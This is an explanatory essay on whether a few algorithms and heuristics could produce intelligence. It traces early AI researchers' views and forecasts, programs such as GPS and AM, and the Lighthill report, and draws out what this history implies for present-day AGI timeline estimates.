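# Could a few algorithms and heuristics have produced intelligence? The question before brain-scale computers, and what it means for AI forecasts

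## What does it mean to say that intelligence needs only a few methods?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Researchers have disagreed from the start about what such a machine requires. In 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, nobody had built a thinking machine or knew whether building one required a clever program or a vastly larger computer.

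In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

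Early AI researchers had very little computing power by later standards. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, a leading scientific computer of the 1950s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) wrote that many early researchers suspected their machines were much too small, and hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. His account is second-hand, since he entered the field well after 1956, and he was arguing for bigger computers, but it fits the Dartmouth proposal's concession about speed and memory. Nobody could settle the matter by experiment, because brain-scale computers would not exist for decades.

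### The basic terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, such as long division. Another example, which McCarthy and colleagues discuss in their proposal, is to try every possible answer to a problem in order and check each one. This works in principle whenever a machine can recognise a right answer, but most interesting problems have too many possible answers to try. A lock with ten dials of ten digits, for example, has ten billion settings.

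A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually shortens the search for a solution but does not guarantee one. For example, a driver looking for an unfamiliar town might always take the road that points most nearly towards it. This rule saves the driver from studying most of the map, but it fails when a river without a bridge lies in the way. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, warns that AI researchers use the word in various ways. One common use is for a formula that estimates the distance from a given point in a search to the goal.

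A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection multiplies the number passing along it by its own strength. These strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains training with photographs of dogs and cats. Writing full instructions for telling the two apart is hard, but one can start with a network in a random state, show it a million labelled photographs, and adjust it slightly after each so that the right answer becomes more likely next time. Karnofsky calls this a brute-force and expensive alternative to programming. The idea of neural networks is as old as the field; the Dartmouth proposal gave "neuron nets" their own heading.

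Computer speed is measured in MIPS or FLOP/s. MIPS, millions of instructions per second, is the older unit and counts instructions of every kind, including those that only compare two numbers or fetch one from memory. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does per second. The two units can't be converted exactly, since an old machine might use one instruction or several dozen for a single FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI system. Because it is a total and not a speed, a slow computer could in principle reach any figure, given enough memory and time.

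### Three meanings of "small"

Someone who says that a small program could be intelligent may mean that its text is short, that it contains few ideas, or that it uses little computation and memory when it runs. People often confuse these three kinds of size, but a program that anyone can download shows how much they can differ.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote *nanoGPT* to train language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. The program has about 300 lines of code for the training procedure and about 300 for the definition of the network. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That network has 124 million parameters, and training it takes about four days on eight A100 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s, so eight of them running at full speed for four days would perform just under 10²¹ FLOP.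 Real training runs fall well short of full speed, but even at a tenth of it, a 1-MIPS computer would need more than two and a half million years to do the same work, generously assuming one FLOP per instruction.

The code also does not grow with the network. The documentation on Mintlify shows that users can load four sizes of GPT-2 into the same code, the largest with 1,558 million parameters. To go from the smallest to the largest, they change a few numbers that set how many layers the network has and how wide the layers are.

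The 600-line count could be considered misleading, because those lines rely on large libraries of other people's code. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) addresses this objection fairly directly. It is a single 200-line file that uses no libraries and both trains and runs a small GPT-style network. Karpathy writes that everything else "is just efficiency". This is right about the ideas but rather misleading about the practice, because the shorter program needs still more computation and would take far longer than four days to train even the smallest GPT-2.

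The training text for *nanoGPT* runs to billions of words and is not part of the program. This matters under the strictest definition of "short", which comes from mathematics. As McCarthy explains, the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that will generate it. Regenerating a GPT-2 network from Karpathy's 600 lines would also require the training text, which takes up more space than the network's parameters. A short training program therefore doesn't prove that the finished network is simple.

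It is harder to count ideas than lines of code. Karpathy's list of the parts of the 200-line file includes a way of cutting text into pieces, a method for working out how each parameter should change, the design of the network, a rule for making the changes, and the loops that train and run it. That is about half a dozen ideas, but the design of the network alone contains several inventions, and another person could fairly count twenty. Even a few ideas can be hard to find. Karpathy describes a decade of work on simplifying methods, most of which other people had already discovered.

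A long program can also need little computation. An expert system, the kind of program that businesses bought in the 1980s, might hold a thousand hand-written rules and apply them by one simple procedure on a modest computer. So a person can be right that intelligence needs few ideas and badly wrong about the size of machine it needs, or the other way round.

### Three views of what was missing

The **few-methods view** is that a small number of algorithms and heuristics, which people could discover and write down, can produce general intelligence. The strong form of the view is that these methods would also run on the computers researchers already had.

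John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, held the strong form for decades. In 2007 he still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them." McCarthy argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers have not yet understood the mechanism that would do the job efficiently. Marvin Minsky, another organiser, was more tentative. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky doubted that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but thought it still possible if the machine had a larger memory.

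**The knowledge view** is that intelligence consists mostly of a very large stock of specific knowledge and skills, so no small set of methods is enough. On this view, a machine becomes generally intelligent only once people have supplied that knowledge and those skills or the machine has learned them.

The contrast between general methods and knowledge was familiar by 1971, when *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) included a section headed "Uniform procedures vs. Heuristic Knowledge". *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gave the fullest early statement of it. Its best example is Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one formula, 42,867,912 structures were possible given only the limits of three-dimensional space. The programmers then added chemical knowledge in stages, beginning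 with how many bonds each atom can form and ending with rules for reading a particular kind of spectrum, until one candidate remained. Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that 43 million processors could have achieved the same saving, perhaps by 1995, but chemists' knowledge was already enough in 1965.

They conjectured that AI already had all the reasoning methods it needed and lacked only knowledge, so they did not think the general machinery of intelligence was complicated. They disagreed with the few-methods view about how much a handful of general methods can do by themselves.

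According to the hardware view, lack of computing power was the main obstacle to progress in AI, and workable methods follow once computers approach the power of a brain.

"Brain-scale" needs a stated measure, because a computer could match the brain in operations per second but have far fewer connections, or the reverse. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared processing speeds, found computers about a million times too slow, and attributed the field's disappointing progress to that gap. He drew an analogy with flight. Birds had long shown that flight was possible, but people with weak engines found it very difficult, and they refined their theory of wings most effectively once they had poor aeroplanes to learn from. He argued that more computing power would likewise let AI researchers experimentally compare schemes that were still too slow to run.

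In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) disagreed with the essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would give human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. But he also allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted. The views differ on which shortage matters most, and one person can hold parts of more than one. A modern language model partly fits each view, because a short program trains it, its parameters hold a great deal of specific knowledge, and its training takes an enormous amount of computation.

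### Forty years on small machines

Suppose researchers spent forty years working on computers far less powerful than a brain. Something close to this happened. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimates that the typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because research groups moved to cheaper machines about as fast as computers improved. The same chapter estimates the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS.

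If the few-methods view is right in its strong form, the size of the machines should hardly matter. One would expect researchers to find some of the principles within forty years, and programs to carry over from one task to another with little change. If that does not happen, either the principles do not exist or they are very hard to find. McCarthy took the second view. Muehlhauser found that by 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and might take anywhere from five to 500 years. Forty years without success is only weak evidence against such a loose belief, but the belief is also too loose to predict when AI will arrive.

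Someone who held the knowledge view would expect many narrow successes and no general one. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and a small computer can hold that many. They also estimated that writers assume their readers share hundreds of thousands of items of common knowledge, perhaps a few million. A program without that knowledge would do well in its own subject but fail absurdly just outside it. They suggested that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. Making programs more general would then require slowly adding knowledge, however fast the computer was.

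If the hardware view is right, AI should do worst at the tasks that take the brain the most computation, above all seeing and hearing. Moravec reported roughly this pattern in the 1970s. One program was better in many ways at algebra and calculus than most people with experience of those subjects, while results in vision, hearing and common sense had been the most disappointing. We would also expect researchers to waste much ingenuity looking for shortcuts that might not exist, and then to make quick gains once computers became more powerful.

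So forty years without general intelligence would surprise only someone who believed both that intelligence needs only a few methods and that those methods are easy to find. Better evidence comes from cases where one thing changes and everything else stays the same, as when someone adds facts to a program on the same computer or runs an old method on a faster computer. Even then, people can disagree about what the evidence shows. Chess programs went from beginner's strength in 1956 to beating the world champion in 1997. Moravec attributes this progress to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that the machines could explore. McCarthy did not dispute the role of computation, but he concluded that the programmers had substituted it for understanding, and that with better understanding a program could play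 as well using far less computation.

This dispute affects AI forecasts. Karnofsky's forecast, which compares AI systems with brains, assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, though he grants that ingenious programming might need much less of it. The early failures matter even more directly to Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), which estimates when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The estimate depends partly on a "regime start-time", the date from which failures to build AGI count as evidence about how hard it is. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson ties that date to the beginning of serious research and mainly uses 1956. Someone who accepts the strong few-methods view has good reason to agree, since on that view the computers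 of 1956 were already big enough for the attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* counts 65 failed years from that date up to 2021. Someone who accepts the hardware view would discount most of those years, much as one would discount attempts at powered flight before there were light engines. If serious attempts became possible only in 2010, say, there would be only eleven failed years, and AGI would look a good deal less difficult. The knowledge view gives no clear starting date, and a forecaster who holds it would do better to ask how much of the necessary knowledge machines had acquired by 2000 and how fast it was growing.

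## What did the first AI researchers expect intelligence to require?

Six years before the Dartmouth workshop, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) published figures for the size of machine that intelligence would need. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer could play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes of questions.

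### Turing's figures

Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, now called bits. Turing inclined to the lower end and believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small part of this, since most of it probably holds visual impressions. He would therefore have been surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is about 125 megabytes, or half of his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It is also about 6,000 times the memory of the computer at Manchester, which held about 165,000 bits, though he thought that engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits.

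Speed worried Turing less. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he expected this margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. This was probably his weakest estimate. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, pointed out that a computer does one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's neurons are active at once. Shannon put the number of neurons at ten billion. If only one in a hundred were active at any moment, and a computer needed a single step to do the work of each, a machine with Turing's thousandfold advantage would still be 100,000 times too slow. Turing could have replied that thinking needs only a small part of the brain, but on these assumptions that part could be no more than about 1/100,000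 of it.

Turing saw programming as the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so 10⁹ digits would take him a million days. He estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never discarded any of their work.

Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Programmers would write only the mechanism, and teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He didn't expect anyone to get the mechanism right the first time, so experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness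 can often think of a remedy. He had already taught one such machine a few things by reward and punishment, though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

Turing therefore held something like the few-methods view about what people had to write, and something closer to the knowledge view about what the finished machine had to contain. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for these views. He was also less optimistic than his 1950 forecast suggests. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The two forecasts are compatible because the 1950 forecast was about a much easier test, fooling an average person fairly often for five minutes.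 It was not a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

### Why a few methods seemed enough

McCarthy and the other Dartmouth organisers also thought programming was a bigger obstacle than the size of the machines, and in their proposal they suggested what some of the missing methods might be. A large part of human thought might consist of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture, though they said nobody had formulated this idea precisely. They also suggested that creative thinking might differ from competent but unimaginative thinking only by some added randomness, guided by intuition, an idea they called attractive but clearly incomplete. If either idea worked, a fairly short program could reproduce a very broad human ability.

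Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to reconstruct why this seemed plausible in 1955. The organisers had long experience of getting useful results from simple models of complicated problems. Computers already did mathematics that people regarded as work for the highly skilled, so there was no obvious reason to expect ordinary English to be harder. Logic and information theory had both advanced quickly. The reconstruction is partly guesswork, as Armstrong and his co-authors say, but each of these facts was available at the time.

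Chess gave researchers the same hope. In a 1983 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected to find the core of human intellect in great chess playing. The researchers believed that certain principles underlay all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other things. Feigenbaum was by then a leading advocate of the knowledge view, so this may be a slightly unkind summary of his opponents. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also mention the obvious objection that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Turing had been less sure about chess. He thought it equally reasonable to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English, and he recommended trying both.

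The early programs gave the optimists better evidence. Minsky said in 1961 that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had two or three years before. Difficulty has no agreed unit, so the figure means little, but the comparison is useful because the computer had stayed the same and only the programs had improved. This was reason to think that better programs would let the same machine solve much harder problems still. Minsky was willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too.

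Herbert Simon, a social scientist who helped write some of the first AI programs, made a more general argument in his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant crossing a beach follows a winding path that would be hard to describe. The ant may be doing something simple, such as heading home and turning aside whenever a pebble blocks the way, in which case the path is complicated because the beach is. Simon proposed that people, too, are fairly simple systems whose behaviour looks complex largely because their surroundings are complex.

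The argument shows that complicated behaviour does not prove a complicated mechanism, but not that the human mechanism is simple. Simon also made his case easier by counting most of what a person remembers as part of the surroundings. Someone who held the knowledge view could accept nearly all of this and reply that the memory is the hard part to build.

### Simon, Minsky and Good on when it would happen

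The best-known forecasts of the period are often quoted without their context, so Muehlhauser tracked down the originals. In a 1957 talk, Simon said that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has handled. He gave no date for this. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which came true thirty years late, and that critics would find computer-composed music aesthetically valuable within the same ten years.

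In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would still have. Simon expected people to keep the advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. He may be right, but the passage doesn't settle it, because Simon was using the economist's idea of comparative advantage, in which each job goes to whoever is relatively best at it. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do, so Simon's claim about what machines could do is still very strong.

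Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

A far more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. It quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, one that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and soon educate itself to genius level. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He said Darrach described seeing the robot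 hurry from office to office, although nobody had demonstrated the robot to him. The article also misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

So the quotation is poor evidence, but Minsky's denial doesn't show that he was cautious in 1970. He later recalled having believed that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying anything like this is from 1981. His 1967 statement is a safer guide to what he thought.

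In 1959 I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within the next century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only about a million of those years were in human form. He inferred that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". People could then build a machine equal to a baby at many times the expense, and one equal to the baby Newton for a small further percentage. They would then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power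 of 8.7 dollars, give or take 1.0 in the exponent, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

This is very different from looking for the core of intellect in chess. If Good was right, a program could play superb draughts and still lack almost everything a lizard has. He thought the step from lizard to baby was mainly a matter of expense and brain size, so his plan was also closer to the hardware view than anything Simon or Minsky proposed. He never claimed that his dates were more than guesses, and he changed them. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the central date he had given eight years before.

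### Doubts within the field

Shannon was the most prominent early AI scientist Muehlhauser found who was sceptical of rapid progress. In 1963 he divided attempts to simulate the brain into logical, heuristic and neurological approaches. In the logical approach, researchers look for a procedure certain to solve every problem of a given class. Hao Wang's program used such a procedure for some theorems of symbolic logic. Shannon objected that many problems have no suitable procedure, and that where one exists, the programmer must already understand the problem in all its detail. He was more hopeful about heuristic programming, which he thought was in its infancy and would make remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years.

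The neurological approach simulates networks of nerve cells. Shannon noted that the brain has some ten billion neurons, while the simulated networks of the day had at best a few thousand. That is a gap of a few million times, or tens of millions using the later count of 86 billion neurons. Shannon did not think larger machines would be enough, because even with ten billion circuit elements, he wrote, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He called the approach important in the long run but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology made a real breakthrough.

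In 1961 he had made a more radical suggestion. Computers were good at long calculations but bad at recognising patterns or exercising judgement, and he suspected that doing the latter efficiently might require a new type of machine, in which no single component does an easily described job. Although he was the field's leading sceptic, he worried more about the ideas for such a machine than about the supply of parts. He thought people might find it very difficult to invent one, but that if they managed it within a few years, the hardware would probably be ready, because components were shrinking so fast.

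Others did not commit to a date. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work in close partnership first, perhaps for 15 years, or 10, or 500.

No survey from the 1950s or 1960s shows how common each opinion was. The earliest that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence:

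| Expected time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were. Some of the early enthusiasm had also worn off by 1972, so we can't infer from the survey what the same people would have answered in 1960. But it does show that Simon's and Minsky's timetables were a minority opinion among their colleagues by then, and that the largest group expected to wait until after 2022.

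### How confident could a careful person have been?

Armstrong and colleagues judge the Dartmouth proposal fairly favourably, given what its organisers could have known in 1955. The organisers were as expert as anyone could be, they had broken the problem into sensible parts, and nobody had solid grounds for calling the tasks unfeasible. However, the proposal did not acknowledge that some parts might be far harder than others.

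Armstrong and colleagues also identify an assumption that people could have questioned at the time. The IBM 701, which the Dartmouth organiser Nathaniel Rochester had designed, held 73,728 bits. Anyone who expected intelligence from such computers had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted, or at least unnecessary for thought. Armstrong and colleagues call this assumption neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. Turing had openly made much the same assumption, and supported it only with a belief about how much of the brain stores pictures.

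The proposal is a slightly awkward test of foresight because it was a plan for a summer's work. Its organisers promised a significant advance on one or more problems, which is much less than solving them. A reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, the version that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh posted on a web forum in 2013, compared the proposal to an estimate for an ambitious industrial project, noting that people often adjust such estimates to fit the deadline and the budget. On this reading, a careful person would have discounted the summer timetable heavily without needing any opinion about the nature of intelligence.

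Muehlhauser asked what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the hopes of optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to them. If he had spent more than forty hours and seriously attempted a forecast, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field. He admits he can't be sure, because he already knew how the field had developed when he read the material. A careful person could certainly have found disagreement. In the 1961 discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism and was not persuaded. When Minsky offered bets about the 704, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

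Pierce's question was fair, because the case for the few-methods view didn't imply a date. Better programs had succeeded on the same computer, which was evidence that ideas mattered, and in 1960 a careful person could reasonably have thought it quite possible that a few more ideas would be enough. But predicting success "within twenty years" also required knowing how many ideas were missing and how hard they were to find. Armstrong and colleagues note that experts tend to forecast badly when a task is unique and they get no feedback on their predictions, and both were true of AI. Much of the research on expert forecasting came later, and faith in long-range forecasting was unusually high in the 1950s and 1960s. Muehlhauser also found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss how soon human-level AI would arrive, so the famous forecasts come from the few people who chose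 to make them. The failure of those forecasts is therefore rather weak evidence about what the whole field believed, and even weaker evidence about how much computation intelligence needs.

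## What happened when programs with a few general methods were built?

Between 1957 and the early 1980s, several groups wrote programs that relied on a few general methods. These working programs are better evidence than forecasts about whether a few methods could produce intelligence.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They had already written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems of symbolic logic, and now wanted one problem-solving method that they could reuse by giving it a description of each new problem. They took the method largely from recordings of students who thought aloud while doing logic exercises.

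The method is called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the desired one, picks the most important difference, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal, which the program handles in the same way.

The Tower of Hanoi is a good small example. Three discs lie on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to the right peg, moving one at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. GPS would proceed as follows:

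1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move, because the other two discs lie on top of it.
2. The new goal is to move the medium disc to the middle peg. The small disc is in the way, so the program moves it to the right peg and then moves the medium disc.
3. The large disc is now free, but the small disc occupies the right peg. The program moves the small disc to the middle peg, on top of the medium one, and moves the large disc to the right.
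4. The next difference is the medium disc. The program moves the small disc to the left peg, the medium disc to the right, and finally the small disc to the right.

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. But it works only because someone has told the program that the position of a large disc matters more than that of a small one. With the opposite order, the program would first put the small disc on the right peg and then have to undo that move.

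In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) devoted a section to the information that people had to provide for each task. For logic, this included twelve rules for rewriting formulas and a table of which rules changed which features. Other tasks needed the same kind of help:

| Task | Actions that people supplied | Differences that people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a disc to another peg | Which peg each disc is on, largest disc first |
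| Measuring water with two jugs | Fill a jug, empty it, or pour it into the other | How much water each jug holds |
| A monkey reaching for hanging bananas | Walk, push a box, climb it, take the bananas | Where the monkey and the box are, and what the monkey holds |

Supplying the actions is fair, since anyone who sets a puzzle has to explain its rules. But people usually work out the differences and their order for themselves, so supplying those is harder to justify.

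Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, asked how one program could represent very different tasks. By 1969 they had tried GPS on eleven kinds, including parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. This was real generality, but the examples were easy. GPS managed a couple of simple integrals, while SAINT, which James Slagle wrote in 1961 for integration alone, solved 84 of 86 problems. Another task was to find a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. No such walk exists, as Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century by counting the bridges that meet at each piece of land. GPS could only keep trying routes, because nobody had given it a description of the problem that let it count bridges.

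According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on the limitations and inflexibility that kept early programs such as GPS from becoming a fully general theory of the mind. He was still working on these problems in the last decade of his life, with a later system called Soar.

### Ten choices and twenty steps

Programs like GPS often have several actions to choose from, and a wrong choice may not fail until many steps later. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps to solve and offers ten choices at each step. Each step multiplies the number of possible paths by ten, so there are 10²⁰ paths in all. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A computer that checked a million paths a second would need about three million years to check them all. A computer a million times faster would need about three years, but if the problem were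 six steps longer, it would also need three million.

A heuristic reduces the number of choices. If it discards seven of every ten, the number of paths falls to about 3.5 billion, and the slower computer finishes in an hour. Dividing the problem can help even more. If someone knows three evenly spaced positions that the solution must pass through, the problem becomes four problems of five steps each. These have a total of 400,000 paths, which take less than half a second to search. Means-ends analysis does something similar in the Tower of Hanoi, where moving the largest disc splits the puzzle in two.

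However, the number of paths still grows exponentially. With three choices at each step, a 42-step problem again has about 10²⁰ paths, so this excellent heuristic only doubles the length of problem the computer can handle. Heuristics also make mistakes. If a problem has a single solution and the rule keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, the computer can still find the solution in about 36% of 20-step problems but only 12% of 42-step problems. And a rule that discards seven choices in ten usually relies on facts about one subject, so it is of little use in another.

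Researchers ran into this problem when they moved on from demonstrations. The computer designer Danny Hillis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, people had invented many principles and powerful methods, but these didn't seem to work on larger, more complicated problems.

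### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, commissioned Sir James Lighthill to judge the field. Lighthill was an outsider, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with comments from specialists in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

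*Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973) identified one general cause of the field's disappointments, researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Theorem proving was a clear case. Mathematical logic had suggested general procedures for finding proofs, and in the 1950s researchers had hoped computers would make these practical. But the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster machines.

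Heuristic programs did better, but Lighthill didn't think this helped the case for AI. He took a heuristic program to be one that stores a large amount of knowledge people have gained by solving problems of the same kind. He therefore credited the intelligence in chess programs to the people who wrote them, and credited the computer with speed and reliability. He found that programs for abstract puzzles worked "when and only when" their authors had put in substantial human knowledge about the subject. He wrote that "general" problem solvers had always performed disappointingly on actual problems.

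Many researchers thought Terry Winograd had just produced a counterexample, a program that could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it, but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from being extended to a much wider subject.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics, and that the inventors of several general schemes, including GPS, had made mistaken predictions that depended on their schemes being adequate. But he expected people to keep inventing such schemes, and thought one would most likely prove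 adequate eventually.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a method and what counts as knowledge. A rule that applies only to chess looks more like knowledge, and on that point Lighthill seems right. But McCarthy knew more about how the chess programs worked. Lighthill thought their modest success depended mainly on the human-devised formula for evaluating positions, whereas experiments had shown that the procedure for choosing which moves to examine was even more important. McCarthy was too hopeful about chess, though. He bet the chess master David Levy £250 that programs would be much stronger by 1978, and lost.

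Lighthill also reported that people studying the subject had generally concluded it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, in the twentieth century. This forecast was considerably better than Simon's or Minsky's. According to the overview in the *Lighthill Report*, his survey caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, which lasted almost a decade.

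### AM and Eurisko

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a more ambitious program, which used heuristic search to look for interesting mathematics instead of solving problems it was given. Douglas Lenat wrote it as a doctoral student at Stanford. The program started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with a couple of dozen slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, many of them empty at first. The program kept a list of possible jobs, such as finding examples of a concept, and did the most promising one first. It then used its heuristics to generate new jobs and concepts.

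AM's route to the prime numbers shows how much a few rules could do. Once the program had multiplication, one heuristic was to look at the inverse of an interesting operation, which led it to the divisors of a number. Another was to look at extreme cases, so it collected numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including arithmetic. It also proposed, but did not prove, known theorems such as unique factorisation, the fact that every whole number above one is a product of primes in only one way.

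AM at first seemed to strongly support the few-methods view. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that it had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, "with amazingly simple methods to boot." But no generation of automated mathematicians followed. As AM moved further from set theory, its heuristics became less useful and more of its new concepts were dull. Lenat concluded that AM had stalled because it could invent concepts but not the new heuristics needed to explore them.

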